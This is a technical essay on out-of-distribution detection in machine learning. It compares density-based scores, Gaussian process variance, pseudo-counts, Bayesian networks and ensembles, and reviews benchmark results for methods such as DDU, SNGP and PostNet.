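Sometimes the inputs that arrive in use can reveal the background. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, assume a set of familiar examples and a second, unlabelled set that may contain both familiar and novel ones. If a fraction r of the second set is novel, its density is m = (1 − r)p + rq, and

m(x)/p(x) = (1 − r) + r · q(x)/p(x)

The left side rises whenever q/p rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. A classifier trained to separate the familiar set from the unlabelled one therefore approximates the best detector without any labelled novelties. It can detect novelties even where the familiar density is high, because a cluster of novelties makes the unlabelled set denser there than familiar inputs alone would. Scott and Blanchard contrast this with density thresholds, which can do arbitrarily badly if the novelties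 are far from uniform and overlap with familiar inputs.

The method works less well when novelties are rare. Scott and Blanchard's bound on the detector's excess rate of missed novelties divides the classifier's excess error by r, the proportion of novelties in the unlabelled set, so an excess error of 0.001 could become 0.1 when r is 0.01. If the unlabelled set contains no novelties, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions, and its output may be useless. Scott and Blanchard therefore mix a few uniformly distributed artificial points into the unlabelled set. If the set contains real novelties, they outweigh these points. Otherwise, the method falls back on a density threshold. The method also assumes that future novelties will resemble those already in the unlabelled set, which is doubtful for the first case of a new disease.

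### No score works against every background

No detector's performance can be guaranteed without an assumption about OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed from a single input, there is some OOD distribution on which the score does no better than chance. They construct one that differs from the in-distribution data but produces the same distribution of scores.

For standard normal inputs, the density depends only on the distance from zero. Suppose an OOD source draws from the same distribution and then takes the absolute value. Its inputs are always positive, but each density value is as common among them as among familiar inputs, so the density score has an AUROC of 0.5. Using the input itself as the score would raise the AUROC to 0.75 here, but would give only 0.5 against a normal source with the same mean and a larger spread. Likelihood ratios have a similar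 limitation, since they are optimal if the assumed background is right but lose power against other backgrounds.

The theorem requires that different inputs can share a score, as they do for any practical detector of images. It also covers only detectors that judge one input at a time. In the example, a hundred positive values in a row would reveal the source, since familiar inputs would produce such a run with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

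Many of the distributions on which a score fails may never occur, which makes the theorem less discouraging. It is also unclear whether the detector fails in the example, since each positive value is an ordinary input that the network can probably handle. These inputs count as OOD only because OOD is defined by source.

### Uniform class predictions outside the training domain

A separate question is what a classifier should predict once an input lies outside its training domain. Liu, Lin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions about the weather but whose users may type anything. The training data say nothing about the correct labels for other topics, so they look for the prediction with the smallest loss in the worst case. Their answer is

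p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · P(in) + (1/K) · P(out)

where P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input is inside or outside the training domain.

For the Brier score, this is because an even prediction over ten classes has a loss of 0.9 whichever label is correct. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below 1/10, and if that class is correct, the loss is above 0.9. Liu, Lin and colleagues state that the result also holds for a broad family of losses that includes the logarithmic one.

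This uniform distribution is over labels, whereas Bishop's is over inputs. A finite list of labels avoids the problem of choosing units, but the result still depends on how someone divided the classes. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so an even prediction gives every unfamiliar image a 60% chance of showing an animal. The argument also assumes that OOD inputs have a correct label among the K classes, but a question about football has no correct label among the weather topics. For such inputs, an even prediction is better understood as a way to abstain.

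The argument works when each input is definitely inside or outside the domain. If that is uncertain, the formula no longer gives the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, and an input has a 50% chance of being inside the domain, where its label would certainly be class 1. The formula gives class 1 a probability of 0.75. If inputs from outside always belong to class 2, the two labels are equally common and the expected Brier loss is 0.625. Predicting 0.5 for each class would guarantee a loss of 0.5.

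The formula has the same form as the ideal prediction under Outlier Exposure, but there a collection of outliers determines p(in | x). Liu, Lin and colleagues assume that the model can quantify P(in) well. For a particular input, this again means choosing q and r. SNGP estimates neither, and the length scale of its kernel determines how quickly predictions become uniform as features move away from the training data.

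## Is low density the same as uncertainty about the answer?

Training density describes where inputs fall, but a prediction depends on the function that maps inputs to labels. How much we can learn about the label at one input from an example at another depends on how that function may behave between them. The density contains no information about this, so Bayesian methods have to specify it with a prior over functions.

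### How far one observation reaches

SNGP's output layer uses such a prior, a Gaussian process. For regression with a fixed amount of noise, the calculation is exact. The variance of the function at a new input x, as given by D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

Here K contains the kernel values between training inputs, k_x contains those between x and each training input, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The labels do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise variance, the variance at x depends only on where the training inputs lie, as the density does.

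Suppose that the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and there is a single observation at distance d. With the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length-scale, the variance is

v = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) / 1.1

This gives a variance of 0.09 at the observation and 0.98 two length-scales away, where the observation barely reduces the variance. If we double the length-scale, we assume that the function varies more slowly, and the variance at that same point falls to 0.67 even though the density of the training data is unchanged.

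Adding observations at one input does little to reduce the variance far from it. A thousand observations at the same input reduce the variance there from 0.09 to 0.0001, but two length-scales away they reduce it only from 0.983 to 0.982.

### Certainty without nearby data

Some priors leave no uncertainty at all where there are no data. Take Bayesian linear regression through the origin, f(x) = wx, where the slope w has a normal prior with variance 1. There is one observation at −5 and one at 5, again with noise variance 0.1. The variance of w falls to 1/(1 + 50/0.1) = 1/501, so

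v(x) = x²/501

At x = 0, between the two training inputs, the training density and the variance are both zero. At the training inputs the variance is 0.05, so the model is less certain there than at x = 0.

This model's answer at 0 was fixed before training, but the answer there is still better determined than at the training inputs if we remove that constraint. When we add an intercept with prior variance 1, the variance is 0.048 at 0 and 0.098 at the training inputs. Both observations help to fix the height of the line at 0, while any error in the slope affects the prediction more towards the ends.

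The table compares five priors on the same two observations. The last one assumes that the function repeats itself every five units.

| Prior over functions | Variance at 0 | Variance at 5 (observed) | Variance at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Any straight line | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian process, length-scale 5 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process, length-scale 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
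| Periodic Gaussian process, period 5 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Only the two ordinary Gaussian processes are less certain at 0 and 10, where there are no data, than at 5. D'Angelo and Henning used a periodic prior to argue that good generalisation can conflict with OOD detection. On periodic data, the model with this prior had an average test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the ordinary kernel, although both figures varied a lot between runs. Its uncertainty did not follow the density of the inputs, because assuming that the function repeats justifies confident predictions far from the data.

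They also describe a more extreme case, in which only two functions are possible and the two differ at every input. Once the data show which one is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere.

### When variance does follow density

For a Gaussian process with the usual squared-exponential kernel, D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the variance as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_i β_i(x) k(x, x_i)

The first term is constant. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training example and adds up the bumps. They conclude that the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density p(x).

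This description is good for sparse data but poor for dense data. With 1, 10 and 100 observations at one input, the variance there is 0.091, 0.0099 and 0.0010, respectively, whereas a constant minus a multiple of the count would soon turn negative. D'Angelo and Henning also warn that the kernel density estimate is likely to deteriorate badly when inputs have many dimensions.

A more exact relation comes from Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*. They study the leverage score, which measures how much an observation at z would influence the fitted function there. Its inverse is

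C_λ(z) = inf { ∫ f(x)² p(x) dx + λ‖f‖² : f(z) = 1 }

The minimum is over the functions that the kernel allows, and ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions. Any f that equals 1 at z must stay away from zero near z unless it is very rough. These nonzero values add more to the quantity being minimized where p is high, so C_λ rises with density and the leverage score falls.

Their theorem gives the rate. As λ shrinks to zero,

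C_λ(z) ~ p(z) · D(λ/p(z))

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one, and D is the value of the same minimum when the density is 1 everywhere. For Matérn kernels, a common family whose parameter ν sets the smoothness of the functions, this becomes

leverage(z) ~ q₀ · λ^(−d/(2ν+d)) · p(z)^(−2ν/(2ν+d))

in d dimensions, where q₀ depends only on the kernel and the dimension. The result has three main conditions:

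- The kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, and its Fourier transform is positive and falls off as a power of the frequency. Matérn kernels satisfy this, including the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖).
- The density is bounded, and at z it is positive and continuous.
- The regularisation λ tends to zero.

A short calculation connects this to the Gaussian process. With n observations and λ = σ²/n, the posterior variance is exactly λ times the leverage score computed from the sample. If that score is close to the one in the theorem, then

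v(z) ≈ q₀ · ( σ² / (n · p(z)) )^(2ν/(2ν+d))

The variance therefore depends on n · p(z), the number of examples per unit of volume. A normalised density gives only p(z). If two training sets come from the same distribution and one is a hundred times larger, their densities are the same, but the larger one leaves less uncertainty at every point where the theorem applies. So p(z) can rank inputs by uncertainty for one model without measuring how large that uncertainty is.

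For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the formula reduces to √(σ²/(2n · p(z))). With 1,000 observations and noise variance 0.1, it gives a variance of 0.010 where the density is 0.5 and 0.032 where it is 0.05. Pauwels and colleagues don't guarantee that a sample will come close to the theorem's values. Their bound, which they call loose, needs λ²√n to be large, but when λ = σ²/n and the noise is fixed, λ²√n shrinks to zero as n grows. The approximation is still good in this example. For evenly spaced inputs, an exact calculation gives 0.010 at the higher density and between 0.030 and 0.033 at the lower one.

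The relation between density and variance weakens as the number of dimensions grows. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, the exponent is 1/(1 + d), so a tenfold drop in density raises the variance by a factor of 3.2 in one dimension, 1.4 in six and 1.005 in 512. Lower-density points still rank as more uncertain, but in hundreds of dimensions even large differences in density may correspond to almost no difference in uncertainty. Smoother priors have larger exponents.

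The variance of these processes stays above zero outside the region where the training distribution has density, no matter how much data we collect. If we know the function exactly up to the edge of the data, the variance for the Laplace kernel in one dimension is 1 − e^(−2r) at distance r beyond the edge, which is 0.18 at r = 0.1 and 0.98 at r = 2. The true density is zero at both points, so we can't use it to tell a small step beyond the data from a large one.

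Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their theorem fails for the squared-exponential kernel, the kernel for which D'Angelo and Henning find the closest resemblance to density. In their simulations, a sudden change in density affected the leverage score well beyond the point where it occurred. The functions that define this kernel's geometry are so smooth that a function's values on a short interval determine it everywhere. With unlimited data on that interval, the posterior variance therefore falls to zero at every input, even where the density is zero. This happens extremely slowly, so "constant minus density" can still describe the variance fairly well for ordinary amounts of data.

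### Counting by how much the density would rise

PostNet obtains a pseudo-count by multiplying the density by the number of examples, so the result depends on the units of the features. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, instead derive a pseudo-count from how much a density model's probability for x would rise if it were trained on x once more. They wanted game-playing programs to seek out unfamiliar situations, but exact counts are useless when almost every screen is new.

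Let ρ be the probability of x before the extra observation and ρ′ the probability after it. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N occurrences of x among n observations in total, then

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an event has been seen 3 times in 100, ρ is 0.03, ρ′ is 4/101 after one more sighting, and the formula returns a count of 3. If the model generalises between similar screens, the count for one screen includes visits to similar ones. One more observation barely changes the probability of a familiar input, so its count is high.

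When ρ′ is small, the formula is close to a version that contains only a ratio:

N ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

The ratio form gives the same count after a change of coordinates. Bellemare and colleagues work with discrete states, which have probabilities rather than densities, so they don't need to account for a volume factor. With continuous features, that factor cancels from ρ′/ρ, as it does from the ratio of familiar to background density. If an extra example in six dimensions raises the density from 0.004 to 0.0042, the ratio form gives a count of 20. Doubling or halving all the features changes both densities by a factor of 64 and leaves the count at 20. The original formula gives 19.9 at first, 20.0 after doubling and 14.6 after halving, because it also contains 1 − ρ′.

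The cancellation requires the model to fit the same distribution in both coordinate systems. A Gaussian meets this requirement after any linear change of coordinates, but not after a nonlinear one. A kernel density estimate meets it only if its bandwidth, the width of each kernel, changes along with the features.

For a kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps of width h, we can work out what the ratio form counts. As long as the density at x is far below the peak of a single bump, the count is approximately

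N ≈ Σ_i exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2h² )

An example at x counts as 1, and an example two bandwidths away counts as 0.14. If we double the bandwidth, the second example counts as 0.61. The Gaussian process's kernel changes in the same way when we double its length-scale. Choosing a bandwidth therefore means deciding how far an example's influence reaches, which a Bayesian would express in the prior.

Rigid density models can give strange counts. If we fit a one-dimensional Gaussian to 1,000 examples by maximum likelihood, the ratio form gives a count of about 2,000 at the centre, twice the number of examples, and 24 at three standard deviations from it. Every example helps to determine the Gaussian's mean and variance, so examples far from a point still affect the count there.

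The theory also needs a learning rate that decays over time, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out. If each observation instead moves the model's probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest state, the implied total n is always 99, even after a million observations.

Bellemare and colleagues compared pseudo-counts with real visit counts in Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a road. The program had visited the starting position about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly and grew with the real counts, but were only a fraction of their size. A bonus for low pseudo-counts helped a program reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier programs had scored close to zero. This is good evidence that pseudo-counts are useful for finding new situations,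 even though their values are inaccurate.

They also prove that, for a mixture of density models, the information gained from seeing x is at most 1/N. But this information is about where inputs fall. Adding a million unlabelled images to a density model's training data can sharply raise the density and the pseudo-count, but it doesn't change the variance of a Gaussian process trained on the labelled images. DDU and PostNet avoid this particular mismatch by fitting their densities only to labelled examples.

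### Do Bayesian neural networks notice unfamiliar inputs?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and its epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between networks drawn from that distribution. Researchers often assume that this disagreement will be high on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning tested the assumption with exact calculations, to rule out errors from approximate inference. Exact calculations are possible because a network with infinitely wide layers and a suitable prior on its weights is a Gaussian process, with a kernel determined by its activation function.

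Unlike the squared-exponential kernel, the ReLU kernel has a prior variance that changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning could not relate the kernel to any distance between inputs. For one hidden layer without bias terms, the prior variance is proportional to the squared length of the input. A ReLU network without biases outputs zero for an all-zero input whatever its weights are, so there is no uncertainty about its output there even before training, as with the line through the origin. An image can therefore have low uncertainty because its pixels are dark, even if the training set contains nothing similar.

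On two-dimensional data from two clusters, the ReLU network's uncertainty followed the clusters visibly less well than the squared-exponential kernel's did. A cosine activation function restored the better behaviour. Finite-width networks, which D'Angelo and Henning sampled with a slow but accurate method, behaved much like their infinite-width versions. Two priors on the weights that both fitted the data well produced very different uncertainty away from it.

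They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 examples per pair. They then compared the most uncertain test digit with the least uncertain picture of clothing, and the digit had much higher uncertainty. This shows only that the two ranges overlap, not how often a random digit would have higher uncertainty than a random clothing image.

They define OOD inputs as those that are unlikely or impossible under p(x), which is also a density criterion. This makes it less surprising that a measure of uncertainty about the function can fail to detect them. They write that Bayesian inference and OOD detection have no intrinsic connection, and the examples with lines and periodic functions support this. A suitable prior can create a connection, but someone has to choose that prior for how it behaves in regions where the data can't correct it.

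### Ensembles that agree more as networks grow

The most common practical substitute for a Bayesian neural network is a deep ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows how its disagreement can disappear without any new data. Suppose we group many networks into sub-ensembles and average the predictions within each group. The total disagreement has two parts:

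I[Y; network | x] = I[Y; group | x] + I[Y; network | group, x]

The first term on the right measures disagreement between the groups' averages, and the second measures disagreement within the groups. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the overall average, so the first term goes to zero. If individual networks' probabilities for some class have a variance of 0.09, the averages of groups of ten have a variance of 0.009. Someone who saw only the groups' predictions would conclude that little epistemic uncertainty remained.

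Kirsch confirmed this on a toy regression problem, using ten sub-ensembles each time and raising their size from 1 to 64. He also split 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers fell and the AUROC declined modestly. This test probably exaggerates the fall in disagreement, because larger groups leave fewer averages to compare, and comparing only two tends to underestimate their variance.

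Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may average over many internal sub-models in the same way. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced their disagreement on both digits and clothing but barely changed accuracy. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly, because disagreement shrank on both kinds of image but remained higher on clothing. Kirsch cites other work in which such ensembles became significantly worse at OOD detection when trained on CIFAR-10.

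Kirsch looked for the hidden sub-models by training masks that each switch off part of one wide network. Ten masked versions disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble of ten networks. But the masks were chosen partly for their diversity, so the procedure may have created some of that disagreement. Kirsch presents the internal averaging as a hypothesis and says his results don't prove it.

Shrinking disagreement is not always a fault. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n when the model class contains the truth and the usual regularity conditions hold. For two classes, it is approximately

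v / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the model's estimate of p. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mutual information is 0.005 when p is 0.5 and 0.026 when p is 0.95. The same spread counts for more where the true answer is nearly certain.

This result holds at every test input, even one with no training examples nearby, because data anywhere can determine the parameters of a rigid model, as in linear regression. Jain and Bates also defend ensembles by distinguishing uncertainty due to the choice of training examples from uncertainty due to randomness in training. They argue that ensembles capture the second kind, and report that it makes up most of the total in their experiments. If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, it should fall when data is added. The fall that Kirsch found came from wider networks or larger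 groups with the data held fixed, so it can't reflect new evidence about the labels.

Disagreement can still be useful for detecting OOD inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared uncertainty measures derived from different losses and found that mutual information detected them best. A measure based on the number of wrong answers worked better for choosing which examples to label next.

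### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rejects both density and uncertainty as definitions of the task. An OOD detector is supposed to determine whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors instead test whether the input's features lie far from the training features, and uncertainty-based detectors test whether the model is unsure which of its labels to assign.

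Distance in feature space fails when features collapse, meaning that the network maps unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

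Label uncertainty fails in a different way, because it can be high even for images from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct, and networks' predictions for them are rightly uncertain. When Li and colleagues used scores based on label uncertainty to separate these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

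They extend the criticism to epistemic uncertainty by imagining unlimited training data. The distribution over the model's parameters would collapse to a point, and epistemic uncertainty would vanish everywhere. OOD inputs would still exist, so being OOD can't be the same as having high epistemic uncertainty. In a test with three classes, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew, until it behaved almost like an ordinary classifier.

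The argument is correct for models whose parameters the familiar data can fully determine, such as the linear layer in that test. It doesn't hold for every prior. With a Matérn kernel, for example, the variance outside the training distribution's support stays positive even with unlimited data. The two questions are still different when the variance is positive. An aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label, like the football question put to the weather chatbot, so knowing perfectly how to separate cats from dogs doesn't help.

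Some of the evidence is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features and treated its remaining errors as ones that no feature-based method could avoid. But a linear classifier can miss differences that a density detects. For example, when both kinds of input are normally distributed with the same mean and the OOD inputs have the larger spread, no straight boundary does better than chance, even though low density is the best score in that case.

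The experiment on irrelevant features is more convincing. Using OOD examples to choose how many directions in feature space to keep raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, the 32 directions that worked well for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. So in-distribution data alone isn't enough to choose which directions a density should cover.

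### Why density can still be a useful proxy

Density has an advantage when the prior over functions is wrong. Suppose the earlier model, which allows any straight line, has observations at −5 and 5, but the true function is x²/25. Both labels are about 1, and the model predicts 0.95 at x = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The true value is 0, more than four standard deviations away. The model's small variance would be correct if the true function were a straight line. A density score would have flagged x = 0 because there are no data there.

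Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, so their predictions between training examples depend less on assumptions that anyone has checked. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point that flexible models learn region by region corresponds exactly to the Matérn result, where the variance falls as n · p(z) rises. Density also needs only one network, so it can't be misled by an ensemble whose members agree for reasons unrelated to the data.

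Density can also understate uncertainty, which is the dangerous error. In the formula for Matérn kernels, the variance depends on σ²/(n · p(z)), so a region with ten times the density and ten times the noise variance of another would be about as uncertain. Density also doesn't measure how quickly the labels change across feature space. With one noise-free observation 0.5 units away, a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 has a variance of 0.22 if its length-scale is 1, and 0.98 if its length-scale is 0.25. A classifier separating two similar species may therefore need many more examples per unit of feature space than one separating cats from trucks.

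## How well do these scores work in tests?

In early tests, DDU used the feature density of a single network to detect OOD images about as well as a deep ensemble of several networks. Later tests confirm this for small images, but they also show that DDU does worse than an ordinary network on some datasets and that its density is a poor guide for some tasks.

### DDU against ensembles

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well various scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 25 runs. Predictive entropy is the entropy of an ensemble's averaged class probabilities, so it includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty.

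| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Energy score | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU had the best score of any single network on all three datasets. Its lead over the ensemble on house numbers is smaller than the paper's error margins, so the two are best treated as equal there. DDU and SNGP both use spectral normalisation, but DDU fits Gaussians after training, while SNGP uses a special output layer. DDU did at least as well as SNGP, which suggests that the features matter more than the layer on top of them.

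For a harder test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O as the OOD images.

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Three networks, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

DDU beat the ensemble on both residual networks but lost to it on VGG-16, which has no bypass connections. This fits the claim that density needs features that preserve distances. But Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that bypass connections may help even without spectral normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the normalisation adds.

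All of these scores are low, partly because ImageNet-O consists of images selected because an existing ResNet-50 had confidently assigned them to ImageNet classes. This selection puts softmax scores at a disadvantage and makes scores that use other information look better by comparison.

### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with published weights for another 20 passes through the data. They tested the epistemic score from each method's original paper on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, and averaged the results over three runs.

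The benchmark separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100, and the far images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near images come from SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, a collection that people checked image by image to make sure it showed no ImageNet objects. The far images show textures, or plants and animals from the website iNaturalist.

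| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| NatPN | 0.256 | 0.220 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

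The CIFAR-10 results agree with the DDU paper. DDU beat the ordinary network by two to three points and matched an ensemble of ten. SNGP, DUQ and PostNet scored lower than the ordinary network.

On ImageNet, DDU was slightly better than the ordinary network on far images but almost ten points worse on near ones. Having too little data per class may have contributed. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix has no variance in at least 700 directions. CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class for 512 features. DDU's network also appears to have started from weights trained without spectral normalisation, and 20 more passes through the training data may not have changed its features enough. Both explanations are guesses, since the benchmark doesn't vary either factor.

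Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU as a sound choice when an ensemble would take too much compute. A single ImageNet network took roughly 3 hours to train, and an ensemble took about 25. But for telling ImageNet classes from similar ones, the ordinary network works better than DDU and takes no more compute.

Datasets labeled "near" are not always harder than those labeled "far." The ensemble scored 0.849 on NINCO, a near dataset, and 0.815 on iNaturalist, a far one. An average score across such datasets depends on which ones the benchmark's designers happened to include.

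On ImageNet, PostNet's scores detect out-of-distribution inputs at close to chance level. Hofman and colleagues take this as support for critics who doubt that evidential methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. But if Shen and colleagues are right that good detection is no evidence that the estimates are faithful, then poor detection is only weak evidence against them.

NatPN's AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are far below 0.5 because it gave the OOD image a higher familiarity score than the CIFAR-10 image in about three out of four pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.744 on near-OOD images and 0.780 on far-OOD images. The results varied little between runs, so chance does not explain them.

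Hofman and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their discussion of OOD detection, and their implementation notes cover PostNet but not NatPN. The network may actually have assigned more evidence to OOD images, or the code may read its output with the wrong sign. Training may also have gone wrong. NatPN had the lowest score on CIFAR-10 in selective prediction, a separate test in which a network does not classify the inputs it is least certain about. The area under its curve of accuracy against the share of rejected inputs was 0.888, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary network.

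The reversal is unlikely to be inherent in the method. In the original NatPN tests, using the evidence to detect house numbers gave an AUC-PR of 78, while guessing would give about 28 if the tests used the full test sets.

### Same networks, different formulas

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of method. An ensemble's epistemic score is usually the mutual information. The credal wrapper, also in the benchmark, uses the same ten trained networks but a different formula. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives. Its score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy that a set of class probabilities within these limits can have.

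Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the first class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The mutual information is 0.06. The credal wrapper's score is 0.35, the difference between the entropies at 0.6 and 0.9.

With the wrapper's formula, the AUROC of the ten networks rose from 0.901 to 0.918 on CIFAR-10's near images and from 0.928 to 0.952 on its far ones. The networks and their predictions were the same, but the new formula moved their AUROC on the far images from slightly below DDU's to clearly above it.

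Hofman and colleagues also tried a formula that comes from counting wrong answers. Its epistemic part is the average of

max_y p_m(y | x) − p_m(ŷ | x)

over the networks m, where p_m is a network's class probability and ŷ is the class that the averaged prediction favours. In the example this is zero, because both networks prefer the first class. Networks agree on the preferred class for most images, familiar or not, so this score is often zero on both sides of the comparison. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.799, and SNGP's from 0.847 to 0.563.

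The use of different uncertainty formulas may also explain part of SNGP's poor showing. In the DDU paper, SNGP was better than softmax entropy at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, scoring 0.911 against 0.894. In *probly*, it did worse than the ordinary network on the same pair. Mukhoti and colleagues used SNGP's predictive entropy, while Hofman and colleagues used the mutual information between 100 sampled outputs. SNGP is designed to give all classes about the same probability when an input is far from the training data. Predictive entropy is high for such a prediction, but mutual information is low if the samples all agree on those even probabilities. The two papers also used different networks, so this is only a partial explanation. For such results, Hofman and colleagues ask that benchmarks state the uncertainty measure as explicitly as the method.

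### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a program repeatedly picks unlabelled examples for people to label and retrains the network on the enlarged training set. Active learning is arguably a more direct test of epistemic uncertainty scores than OOD detection, because a high score is supposed to mean that the network would learn something from the example's label.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 handwritten digits and added the five highest-scoring images at a time. The network needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy when they scored images by DDU's density, and 245 when they used softmax entropy. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 labels with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy. DDU did well even though 20 images is only about two per class, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix, so a density can evidently rank images usefully even when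 its values are unreliable.

Another active-learning test used a pool of 60,000 ambiguous digits from Dirty-MNIST and only 1,000 clear ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when images were chosen by density, while accuracy peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy. The ensemble's mutual information also did well, but DUQ, SNGP and the feature density of a VGG-16 did much worse than DDU. This is good evidence that choosing images by density does not favor ambiguous ones, though the advantage would usually be smaller than in this pool, which had sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one.

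These experiments compared the scores with each other but not with choosing examples at random. Hofman and colleagues added that comparison, using CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one describing printed letters and one synthetic with five classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds of labelling. Margin sampling picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability.

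| Network and selection rule | Letters | Artificial data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| DDU, class probabilities | 0.956 | 0.839 | 0.819 |
| SNGP, epistemic score | 0.286 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| PostNet, epistemic score | 0.880 | 0.390 | 0.795 |
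| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

DDU's density did better than random choice by one point on the letters and two points on CIFAR-10, but worse by 18 points on the artificial data. On all three datasets, it did worse than a score computed from the same method's class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 that score was softmax entropy, which density had clearly beaten in the DDU paper's own experiment on the same dataset.

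The size of the failure on the artificial data is hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes the labelling budget as ten rounds of 1,000 labels in one place and fifteen rounds of 100 in another. With either budget, the first training set has at most about 200 examples per class for a network with 1,024 features. The network used for tabular data also lacks the bypass connections that DDU relies on. On letters, SNGP and DUQ have average accuracies of only 20% to 29%, which means that the classifiers themselves barely learned the task.

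Choosing the examples with the lowest density can also work badly because they are outliers, and few test inputs resemble them. In the earlier two-class example, only about 1% of inputs have a density below 0.0008. A program that chose all its examples from that region would learn little about the other 99%, including the overlap between the classes, where most mistakes happen.

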